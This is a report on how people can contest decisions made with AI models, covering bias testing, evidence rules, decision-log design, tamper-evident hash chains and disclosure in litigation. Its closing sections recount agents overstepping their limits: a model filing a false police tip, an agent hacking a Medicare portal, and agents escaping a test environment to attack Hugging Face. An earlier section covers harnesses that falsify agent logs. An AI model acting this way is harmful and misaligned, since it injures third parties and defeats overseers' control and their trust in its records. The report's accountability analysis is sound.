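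This result would apply to the question in general. To test a single grant, the expert could submit its description 200 times as written and 200 times with the other group's name. If ChatGPT's output was "yes" 190 times for the original and 30 times for the altered version (again, invented numbers), the difference would be 80 points, give or take six. That would be strong evidence that this grant would have received a "no" if it had concerned Irish Americans.

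### What the test needs, and how an opponent would attack it

The expert needs access to the same model version, the exact question, the descriptions, the settings and system instructions, and permission to submit several hundred requests, which would cost very little. She doesn't need the source code or the numbers the model has learned. In the grants case, the version Fox used would be the hardest to get, and a test on its successor is only indirect evidence about it.

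Nobody outside UnitedHealth can freely submit patients' files to nH Predict. The patients would have to request a test under Rule 34, in which the company would run altered files or let an expert run them under supervision. The test needn't disclose any code, but UnitedHealth could still object that the reasons for an estimate are irrelevant to a contract claim. Derek Mobley has a better argument for such a test because he alleges discrimination and is suing the vendor itself.

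An opponent will first look for edits that changed more than the expert intended. Arcuschin and colleagues admit that their software sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the mismatch rather than to the religion. In the grants test, a description of Irish Americans in San Francisco's Chinatown would have the same problem.

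Selective reporting is the other obvious target. If an expert tests 20 facts that make no difference, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence as they tested more facts. A court should want to see every test the expert ran, including those that found nothing.

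Even a sound test measures only the model. If a manager reviewed the model's recommendation before rejecting an applicant, the applicant must still show that the manager followed it.

### How judges decide what a jury may hear

In an American federal court, the expert who ran the test would testify under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling her must show that, "more likely than not," her testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. That standard has been in the rule's text since 2023. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had previously treated these requirements as questions of how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether to admit it.

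A comparative test with a clear method and a known margin of error should have a good chance of satisfying Rule 702. Its weakest point is its application to the case if the expert had to use a different version of the model. An expert who read the model's written reasoning and told the jury that this reasoning caused the decision would be less likely to satisfy the rule, because the hint experiments give the other side good grounds to call that method unreliable.

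Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party presents a model's conclusion without an expert. For example, a police officer who doesn't know how a facial recognition program works might tell the jury that it identified the defendant. The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such cases.

The first draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "basic scientific instruments", according to the text reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

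Many critics thought that draft covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

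Others doubted that the problem existed yet. One witness, in testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), reported finding no case in which a party had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be correct, because AI evidence includes non-generative tools such as facial recognition, and reported decisions omit much of what happens at trial.

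Some critics also feared that the rule would invite parties to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Courts can already admit such evidence, but a rule describing how to do so might still make the practice more common.

In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The draft's official note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing how the system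 learned and producing, for example, studies that show a low error rate.

Even this draft may not advance. The committee planned an October 2026 symposium to consider whether it needed the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Ontario has gone further, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026), which expected the text of the province's draft rules in November.

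Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it was true. Bellin would extend this rule, and the existing framework for deciding which statements to admit, to the output of AI models. Furman's committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

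None of these proposals would have kept ChatGPT's answers out of the grants case. The scholars offered the answers to prove what officials had relied on, not to prove that the projects were DEI. The answers were good evidence of that reliance even if every one was wrong.

An insurer that wants to use a model's estimate to prove that a patient had recovered, however, needs the estimate to be accurate. Under the revised draft's note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A judge could ask the same questions under Rule 702 today if the insurer's expert relied on the estimate, and an insurer with no log would have trouble answering them.

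## What would a log have to contain for a decision to be contestable?

A decision log is a record, made at the time, of what a model received, what it returned and what people did with the output. Engineers usually design logs to help them find faults, but a decision log is for someone who wasn't there and who may think the decision was wrong. The best way to choose its contents is to work back from what a challenger must prove.

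Suppose a state agency cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 28 after a model recommends the cut. To contest the cut, she has to establish that the agency used a model on her case, what facts and instructions the model received, what it returned, who reviewed the answer and for how long, and what changed before the notice went out.

### The fields

| Field | What to save | Question it helps to answer |
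|---|---|---|
| Record number | A number for this decision, printed on the notice | Did the agency use AI on her case? |
| Tool and version | The product, the exact model release and its settings | Can an expert test the same model? |
| Input | The data as the model received it, including documents that software looked up | Did the decision rest on the right facts? |
| Instructions | The prompt and the system instructions in force that day | Did the model apply the legal test or a different one? |
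| Rule | The version of the policy or formula in use | Had the agency properly adopted it? |
| Outputs | Every answer in full, including discarded ones | What did the model recommend, and did anyone choose between answers? |
| Reviewer | Name, job and power to overrule the model | Did someone entitled to decide make the decision? |
| Review | What the reviewer saw, when they opened it and when they signed | Was the review real or symbolic? |
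| Changes | Differences between the output and the decision, with a reason for accepting or changing it | Whose judgement was it? |
| Notice | The letter and the date it went out | Do the stated reasons match the real ones, and when does time to appeal run out? |
| Deletion date | The day the agency may erase the record | Should the record still exist? |

Discarded answers are the easiest item to lose. An official who dislikes a recommendation can run the model again and save only the answer she prefers. If the log holds only one answer, nobody can tell from it whether she discarded others.

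Review times are better evidence that a reviewer didn't read a file than that she did. A nurse who opened a 60-page file and signed 41 seconds later did not read it, but one who signed after 40 minutes may have studied it or left it open while she did something else.

Reviewers should also have to give a reason when they accept a recommendation, which the Home Office's immigration tool doesn't require. Busy reviewers will paste in a stock sentence, but the same sentence in 400 files would be good evidence that nobody had considered those cases individually.

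It is less clear whether the log should include a model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out of its design because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because the vendor's contract may forbid customers to log it. The reasoning can still be useful evidence even if it isn't the real cause of the answer, so an agency that receives it should save it with the output where its contract allows.

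### When an agent takes many steps

An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database, sending an email or getting help from another agent. A wrong fact can enter at step eight of 200 and determine everything that follows, so a log of only the final answer is not enough to contest the decision.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed activity logs, and identifiers that link each action to an agent, its user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, attaches the identifier to a single instance, such as one chat session, just as a registration number identifies one aircraft and not only its type. This matters because two copies of the same agent can work on the same file, and only one may have made the mistake.

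Many agents use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across organisations, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

An agent's log therefore needs these fields for each step:

| Field | What to save | Question it helps to answer |
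|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | An identifier for this instance and for the agent that created it, with software versions | Which agent acted? |
| Delegated authority | What the agent was allowed to do, for whom and until when | Did it exceed its authority? |
| Tool call | The exact request and the result | What did the agent look up or change? |
| Message | The sender, recipient and full text of messages between agents | Where did a wrong fact come from? |
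| Human authorisation | Who approved the task or action, in a record the agent cannot write | Who is answerable? |
| Task number | One number shared by every record of the task, across all the companies involved | Can anyone put the steps in order? |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to explain why the authorisation record has to come from outside the agent. A firm promises that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and logs the click. But the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, holds no approval for that recipient and document. The logged click proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation under a user's account.

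If the server's records are complete, that one email disproves the firm's promise. To prove the promise true, the firm would need matching records for every email. Patients have the same advantage when an insurer claims that a doctor reviews every denial, because the insurer has to account for all its denials and a patient needs to find only one that no doctor reviewed.

Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct entry.

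### What do the standards require?

None of the main standards for these logs was final by September 2026, and most were not written for people contesting decisions.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets general requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. National bodies voted on the first full draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Zhao reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by September. Whether it has since been published is unconfirmed.

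A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's logging duty and refers to the international standard. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its May draft, went out for comment and was awaiting approval in late September. The draft covers storage, retention, log protection and which events to record. Its only heading on the people involved in a review is under remote biometric identification, so a benefits or recruitment tool's log might comply without identifying the reviewer.

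The most specific list for agents comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, drafted it, and an IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September. Under the July text from IETF (2026), audit records must include at least:

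- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource it used
- the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and a number linking related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and why

Zhao points out that this minimum requires recording the action but not its details. A log could comply by recording that an agent sent an email but not who received it. For a benefit claim, it could record that the agent opened an assessment but not which one.

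A separate individual IETF draft from May would link a user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. The IETF discussed agent traceability again at its San Francisco meeting, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

American government work is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an agent standards initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their proposed project would start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out external agents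 from untrusted sources. In October NIST was still explaining general principles in blog posts such as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### How to make later changes visible

An organisation that keeps its own log can edit it after a complaint. It cannot easily hide the edit if it takes these steps:

1. It runs each record through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint.
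2. It includes the previous record's fingerprint when it calculates the next one, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
3. It regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, who saves it with the date.
4. In a dispute, an expert recalculates the chain from the disclosed records and compares the result with the deposited fingerprint.

A reader can check a toy version by hand. Each record contains one number. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 37, adding the number and keeping the last three digits gives the record's fingerprint. For the first record, the previous fingerprint is zero.

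| Record | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hours the model recommended | 28 | 0 × 37 + 28 = 28 | 028 |
| 2. Seconds the nurse had the file open | 41 | 28 × 37 + 41 = 1,077 | 077 |
| 3. Hours in the notice | 28 | 77 × 37 + 28 = 2,877 | 877 |

That evening, the agency sends 877 to the state auditor. After the woman appeals, someone changes 41 seconds to 600. The second fingerprint becomes 636, and the third becomes 560 (636 × 37 + 28 = 23,560). The auditor still has 877, so the change is obvious. If the agency had sent nothing to the auditor, it could have recalculated the whole chain and presented 560 as the original.

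The toy rule is too weak for real use. Changing 41 seconds to 1,041 produces the same fingerprints, 077 and then 877, so someone could make a 41-second review look like a 17-minute one without the fingerprints revealing the change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to make two records with the same fingerprint.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained timestamps to work by the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta in the early 1990s, and similar public logs now cover the certificates that secure websites. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the log. A timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain could serve as the outside party.

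Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of depositing fingerprints on a low-cost blockchain at only about $2.30 for 100,000 events, with one deposit for every 100 events. Less frequent deposits cost less but leave more time to rewrite recent records unnoticed. The newest record is the easiest to alter without detection, because no later fingerprint depends on it. In the team's tests, a chain without batching or outside deposits revealed edits at nine of ten positions but missed the edit to the last record.

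### Can anyone prove which model gave the answer?

A fingerprint can also work as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The agency publishes the fingerprint of its decision rule before using the rule. If a court later orders disclosure, anyone can check whether the disclosed rule is the one the agency committed to.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could prove that it had reached a person's result by applying the rule it had committed to to her data, without disclosing the rule. She would know that the agency had not made up a special rule for her, but she still couldn't tell whether the rule was fair.

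Such proofs used to be impractically slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers it has learned). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists much faster systems, although the tests used different hardware and security settings. One proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019. Another, from the vendor Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single data-centre chip. At that rate, proving a 300-token recommendation would take about six seconds.

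The vendor would have to run the prover, and proofs for the largest commercial models may take much more computation. A proof would help if a challenger suspected that the vendor had secretly substituted a smaller model, which is hard for users to detect from outside. But the woman who lost 12 hours of care probably doesn't need a proof. If the agency admits that its saved output is genuine, she can focus on whether the input was right and whether the nurse reviewed the output.

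### What if nobody made the entry?

A hash chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit, but the log may still be incomplete. Suppose the model first recommended 38 hours, the agency ran it again and got 28, and only the second run went into the log. The three records would still produce 877, so the chain would not reveal the missing run.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the logs of coding agents. A program called a harness runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the chain's verification. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

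Logs also lose entries by accident. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests.

Careful reading is a poor safeguard against altered logs. When researchers changed one item in each log, the majority verdict of three human readers caught 37% of the changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine logs. AI examiners did somewhat better, but the one that caught the most changes also wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine logs.

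Comparing the log with a second record written by a separate system worked far better. The second record contained the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes the agent started. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls also matched the second record exactly.

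The second record has to cover the agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model. In another test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the traffic record also showed the false pass. The record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result. In a benefits case, a provider's log could likewise confirm what the agency sent to the model, but not whether the agency's own database was right.

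### Which remedy closes the gap?

The model's provider is best placed to keep a second record, since it receives every request and does not share the agency's interest in winning the appeal. Under zero data retention, however, it keeps nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the time and fingerprint of each exchange, which would prove how many runs there were without storing anyone's medical history. The provider would still have no record of runs on the agency's own computers.

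A network gateway, a checkpoint that all office internet traffic passes through, can log the use of several AI providers at once, but it misses a chatbot on an employee's phone. Its logs are also weaker evidence if the organisation being sued controls the gateway, unless the gateway deposits fingerprints of those logs with an outsider.

A signed statement that no AI was used also covers use on a phone, but signers can attest only to what they know. Michael McDonald could honestly have signed one about the humanities grants, because nobody had told him ChatGPT was used. The people who did the work should sign, and the statement should cover drafting and summarising as well as the final choice. Otherwise an agency could give the same answer Salient received, that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids.

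Printing a record number on the notice costs almost nothing and lets the recipient know what to ask for. It also prevents the agency from later denying that the record existed. But an agency that wants to hide its use of AI can leave the number out.

The most useful rule would combine these remedies by requiring every unfavourable notice to carry either a record number or a signed statement that no AI was used, and requiring the provider or a gateway to keep an independent count of runs. An agency could then no longer conceal AI use by saying nothing, though an employee who used AI on a private phone and lied about it could still avoid detection.

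### How much storage would it take?

The estimates below assume that a short decision uses about seven pages of text, including the input, instructions and answer, and that a long agent run has 200 steps, each adding about three pages. Each step's structured record takes 512 bytes, the figure from Bindschaedler and colleagues. The second writer's copy is 1.08 times the size of the log, the minimum Dai and colleagues calculated. Storage costs an assumed $300 per terabyte per year.

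| | One million short decisions | One million agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 24 KB each | 200 × 10 KB each |
| Structured records | 0.5 KB each | 200 × 0.5 KB each |
| One copy | About 25 GB | About 2.1 TB |
| With the second writer's copy | About 51 GB | About 4.4 TB |
| Storage cost per year | About $15 | About $1,300 |

A badly designed agent log could be almost a hundred times larger. Many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the log saves each request in full, a run takes 10 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 201 MB, and a million runs take 201 TB, at about $60,000 a year. Saving each message once and referring back to it avoids this. Dai and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Their second record was 2.78 times the size of the logs because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step.

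Images and recordings would need much more space than text.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

A log of benefit decisions contains many medical details, which can be deleted without breaking the chain if the chain contains only fingerprints and the sensitive text sits in separate encrypted storage. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted text once its retention period ends but keeps each row's fingerprint, so the chain can still be verified. The fingerprints should include a random number, because otherwise anyone could discover a short entry such as "28 hours" by trying every likely value. It is unsettled whether this kind of erasure always satisfies European privacy law.

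The agency should set the deletion date just after the person's last deadline to appeal or sue, and suspend it if a dispute begins.

Encryption also limits how much a single dispute exposes. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, so an investigator who needs three records out of a thousand can open just those three. But if a court orders the agency to hand over the key for a whole batch, every record in it becomes readable. Judges should therefore order agencies to hand over only the keys to particular records. A separate body, such as the court or an auditor, could hold the master key so that a thief who broke into the agency would get only encrypted text.

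*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if agent identifiers leak, attackers could use the logged activity to pick out valuable targets. To reduce this risk, the log can use a new random identifier for each task and store the link to a named person separately. Reviewers may also fairly object to having their working times logged. The agency could limit the use of those times to appeals and checks on review quality, and forbid managers from using them to set speed targets.

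Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than vendors suggest, because the log needs to identify the model's version but doesn't need to include its code or weights. The affected person can see the input and output in her case without learning how the model works. A vendor's general system instructions may deserve a protective order, but instructions on when to cut a person's benefits should not be secret from her, because they are the test the government applied to her.

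### One benefit denial, from notice to hearing

The woman's hypothetical case shows how the fields work together. On 2 March she receives a notice that her care will fall from 40 hours a week to 28. It states that an AI agent recommended the change, gives record number 48213, and explains how to get the record and ask for a hearing. Medicaid recipients can normally keep their existing benefits during an appeal if they ask in time, and can see their case file before the hearing. She asks for both with a legal aid lawyer's help.

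The lawyer starts with the input. It contains a 2024 assessment from before the woman's stroke, although a nurse had reassessed her in February. The log of tool calls shows that the agent used the old assessment because it had searched the records system for "assessment" without a date and taken the first file it received.

The model's instructions were to recommend the fewest hours "consistent with safety", but the test in the state's published rule is how much help a person needs with daily life. The lawyer can therefore also argue that the model applied a stricter test than the law allows, whichever assessment it used.

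The log shows that a nurse with the power to overrule the model opened the file, signed 41 seconds later and gave no reason for agreeing. It has no other entry under her name, though the agency suggests at the hearing that she had studied the case earlier. An expert recalculates the log's hash chain and gets the same fingerprint that the auditor received on the evening of 2 March, so nobody has changed the recorded length of the review since then.

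The state's central IT department runs the gateway, and its count lists two runs for record 48213, but the agency's log contains only one. The hearing officer orders the department to unseal the missing exchange. In that run, the agent had found the February assessment, and the model had recommended 38 hours. The agency says the connection timed out and the software tried again, which is plausible. The lawyer doesn't need to prove bad faith, because the missing run supports her main point that the wrong assessment produced the cut.

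The hearing officer restores the 40 hours until the agency makes a new decision based on the February assessment. Nobody at the hearing has to explain how the model turned either assessment into a number of hours. If the log had contained the right assessment, the right legal test and a nurse's specific reasons after a 20-minute review, it would have helped the agency instead, and the woman would have needed medical evidence that 28 hours was too few.

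## How much AI behaviour can legal challenges reach?

An appeal can restore one woman's home care, but discovery could protect many more people if organisations treated everyone better because they expected to have to disclose their records. In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) argues that the prospect of disclosure does deter harm and change how whole industries behave. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce statutes, and discovery gives plaintiffs a power like an agency's subpoena.

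Litigation discovery works best as a check on AI where the law lets victims sue, as Derek Mobley and the Illinois homeowners are doing under discrimination statutes. It is poorly suited to the newer AI rules, such as Colorado's AI law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Older statutes can also block private claims, as the Medicare Act did with most of those against UnitedHealth.

Organisations can also learn from being sued. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, argues that complaints and discovery show an organisation things it did not know about its own conduct. Her examples come largely from hospitals and police departments. A hospital may find an error that no nurse reported, but only if it studies its malpractice files for that purpose, and many organisations leave lawsuits to their lawyers.

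Lawsuits over benefits have exposed a software fault in one state and halted testing in another. Ethel Jacobs's lawsuit led Arkansas to learn that its software ignored diabetes, a fault that nearly 200 ordinary appeals had failed to expose. On legal advice, Idaho stopped testing its budget tool because it was being sued.

### How many people appeal?

Medicare Advantage offers the best figures on how few people challenge a decision. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million denials never appealed.

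The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. These figures measure something different from KFF's, which count appeals to insurers over any service that needed advance approval. The lawsuit mostly concerns nursing stays that UnitedHealth cut short. Patients in that position normally appeal to an outside reviewer, often with only a day or two to do so, and KFF's figures exclude those appeals.

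The 0.2% figure may come from another market. People with plans sold under the Affordable Care Act appealed just under 0.2% of denied claims in 2021, but many of those claims were for care already received, so patients had less reason to appeal. The alleged 90% figure includes reversals by administrative judges at a later stage. The government is testing the collection of data for each type of service and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027, which may settle the question.

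The four-in-five reversal rate on appeal can overstate the share of all denials that are wrong, because people tend to appeal their strongest cases. KFF also notes that some reversals may happen because the original request lacked a document. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019, which found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, at least 150,000 more than they reversed on appeal.

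None of these figures separates decisions made with AI from the rest, and an appeal rarely shows whether AI was used. The patient sees the model's estimate only if someone saved it in her claim file and the insurer treats it as part of that file. The reviewer considers whether she needs the care, not how the insurer decided to deny it. If she wins, the dispute ends and she has no reason to ask about the model.

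A few plaintiffs can obtain discovery about a widely used tool through a class action. Eight named plaintiffs, for example, obtained an order for documents on a tool that UnitedHealth had used for thousands of patients. The appeal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much discovery can reveal, although it is a good indication of how few people get relief.

### What keeps people out of court?

Someone who suspects that a model was involved may still lack standing, the right to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked thousands of people as possible matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people recover damages for the false label because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 people had the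 same label in their files but could not prove that anyone outside the bureau had seen it, and the Court held that they lacked standing. A person whom a model has wrongly scored may likewise be unable to sue until somebody uses the score.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator and often forbid group claims. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 2018 that these clauses bound more than half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States, about 60 million people. Arbitrators can order parties to produce documents, but usually fewer than a court would, and their decisions are rarely public. In AI cases, the ban on group claims matters more than these limits, because one worker's claim is seldom worth the cost of hiring an expert. Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies, which can still sue.

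Documents produced in discovery can stay hidden after a settlement. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so the next patient's lawyers may have to start discovery from the beginning.

The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. Someone flagged by an intelligence agency's model would face the same privilege and might have no other evidence.

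The cost of discovery can be a barrier, but a reviewer of Schwartz's article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, cites research showing that it is modest in most cases. In a 2009 survey by the federal courts' research centre, the median cost of a case with some discovery, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. AI cases are likely to cost more, since the Idaho plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on experts alone. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) argues that there is very little reliable evidence on discovery and that people rely on a few memorable examples instead.

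*Discovery as Regulation* describes how the Supreme Court's worry about the cost of discovery became a justification for requiring more facts in a complaint. Even a patient with a modest request must therefore meet a standard that partly reflects the expense of giant corporate cases.

### How long does disclosure take?

| Case | Decision or first use | What came out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
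| Arkansas home care | Algorithm replaced nurses' judgement in 2016 | The software fault, in court in 2016 | Less than a year |
| Humanities grants | Cancelled in April 2025 | ChatGPT's role, from January 2026 | About nine months |
| Idaho care budgets | Cut around 2011 | The formula within weeks of the lawsuit; the bad data by the 2016 ruling | About five years for the data |
| UnitedHealth | nH Predict in use from July 2019; lawsuit in 2023 | An order in March 2026 to disclose how it works | More than two years from lawsuit to order |
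| SCHUFA | Loan refused in 2018 | A ruling in late 2025 that OQ was owed an explanation | More than seven years |

In most of these cases the challenger got something, so the usual wait may well be longer. Even the quickest disclosures took far longer than the 30 days that some AI providers keep prompts. By the March order, UnitedHealth had been using nH Predict for more than six and a half years.

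### When an agent acts and nobody knows

All of those cases began with someone who knew they had lost money, care or a loan. But an AI agent can affect people without notifying anyone.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

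The police had the record all along but had no reason to look for it. Because the tip led to nothing, probably no one has standing to sue over it. If a false tip had instead named a man and detectives had searched his home, his lawyer could have asked for the tip, but it would have looked like it came from an anonymous member of the public.

The Australian case had a more obvious victim. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it used an address meant for security tips from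 the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

The public learned of the breach on about 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that patients' records had been accessed. Patients could not check this themselves, and without a sign that an agent had read their files, they would have little basis for a claim.

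Both companies found these actions by searching their own logs, which outsiders could not easily have done. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to trace earlier incidents in which models reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A judge would be unlikely to let a plaintiff with only a vague suspicion search on that scale.

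The companies also decide how much to tell the public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified each government agency and described the impact as minimal. Those are reasonable grounds for discretion, but people who used an affected website cannot tell from the report that they might want to ask questions.

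These agents were working for their developers. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip under a zero data retention contract, the developer would have had no transcript to search.

### What could California's lawsuit bring out?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a more serious incident, in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has published accounts of far fewer incidents, though the two counts may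 be based on different definitions.

The state had already demanded documents from OpenAI in an investigative subpoena served on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Seven weeks later, the state complained that its subpoenas had produced little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. It told Boone, for *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

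If the suit survives an early attempt to dismiss it, the state could ask for:

- a dated list of the 80 or so losses of control, with the logs for each
- records of which monitoring systems were running, and when anyone read their alerts
- internal warnings about the test environment before July
- messages about whom to notify, and when

The state could also take sworn testimony from the staff who approved the tests. The logs would show what the agents did, but the messages and testimony would be better evidence on the state's main allegation, that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate.

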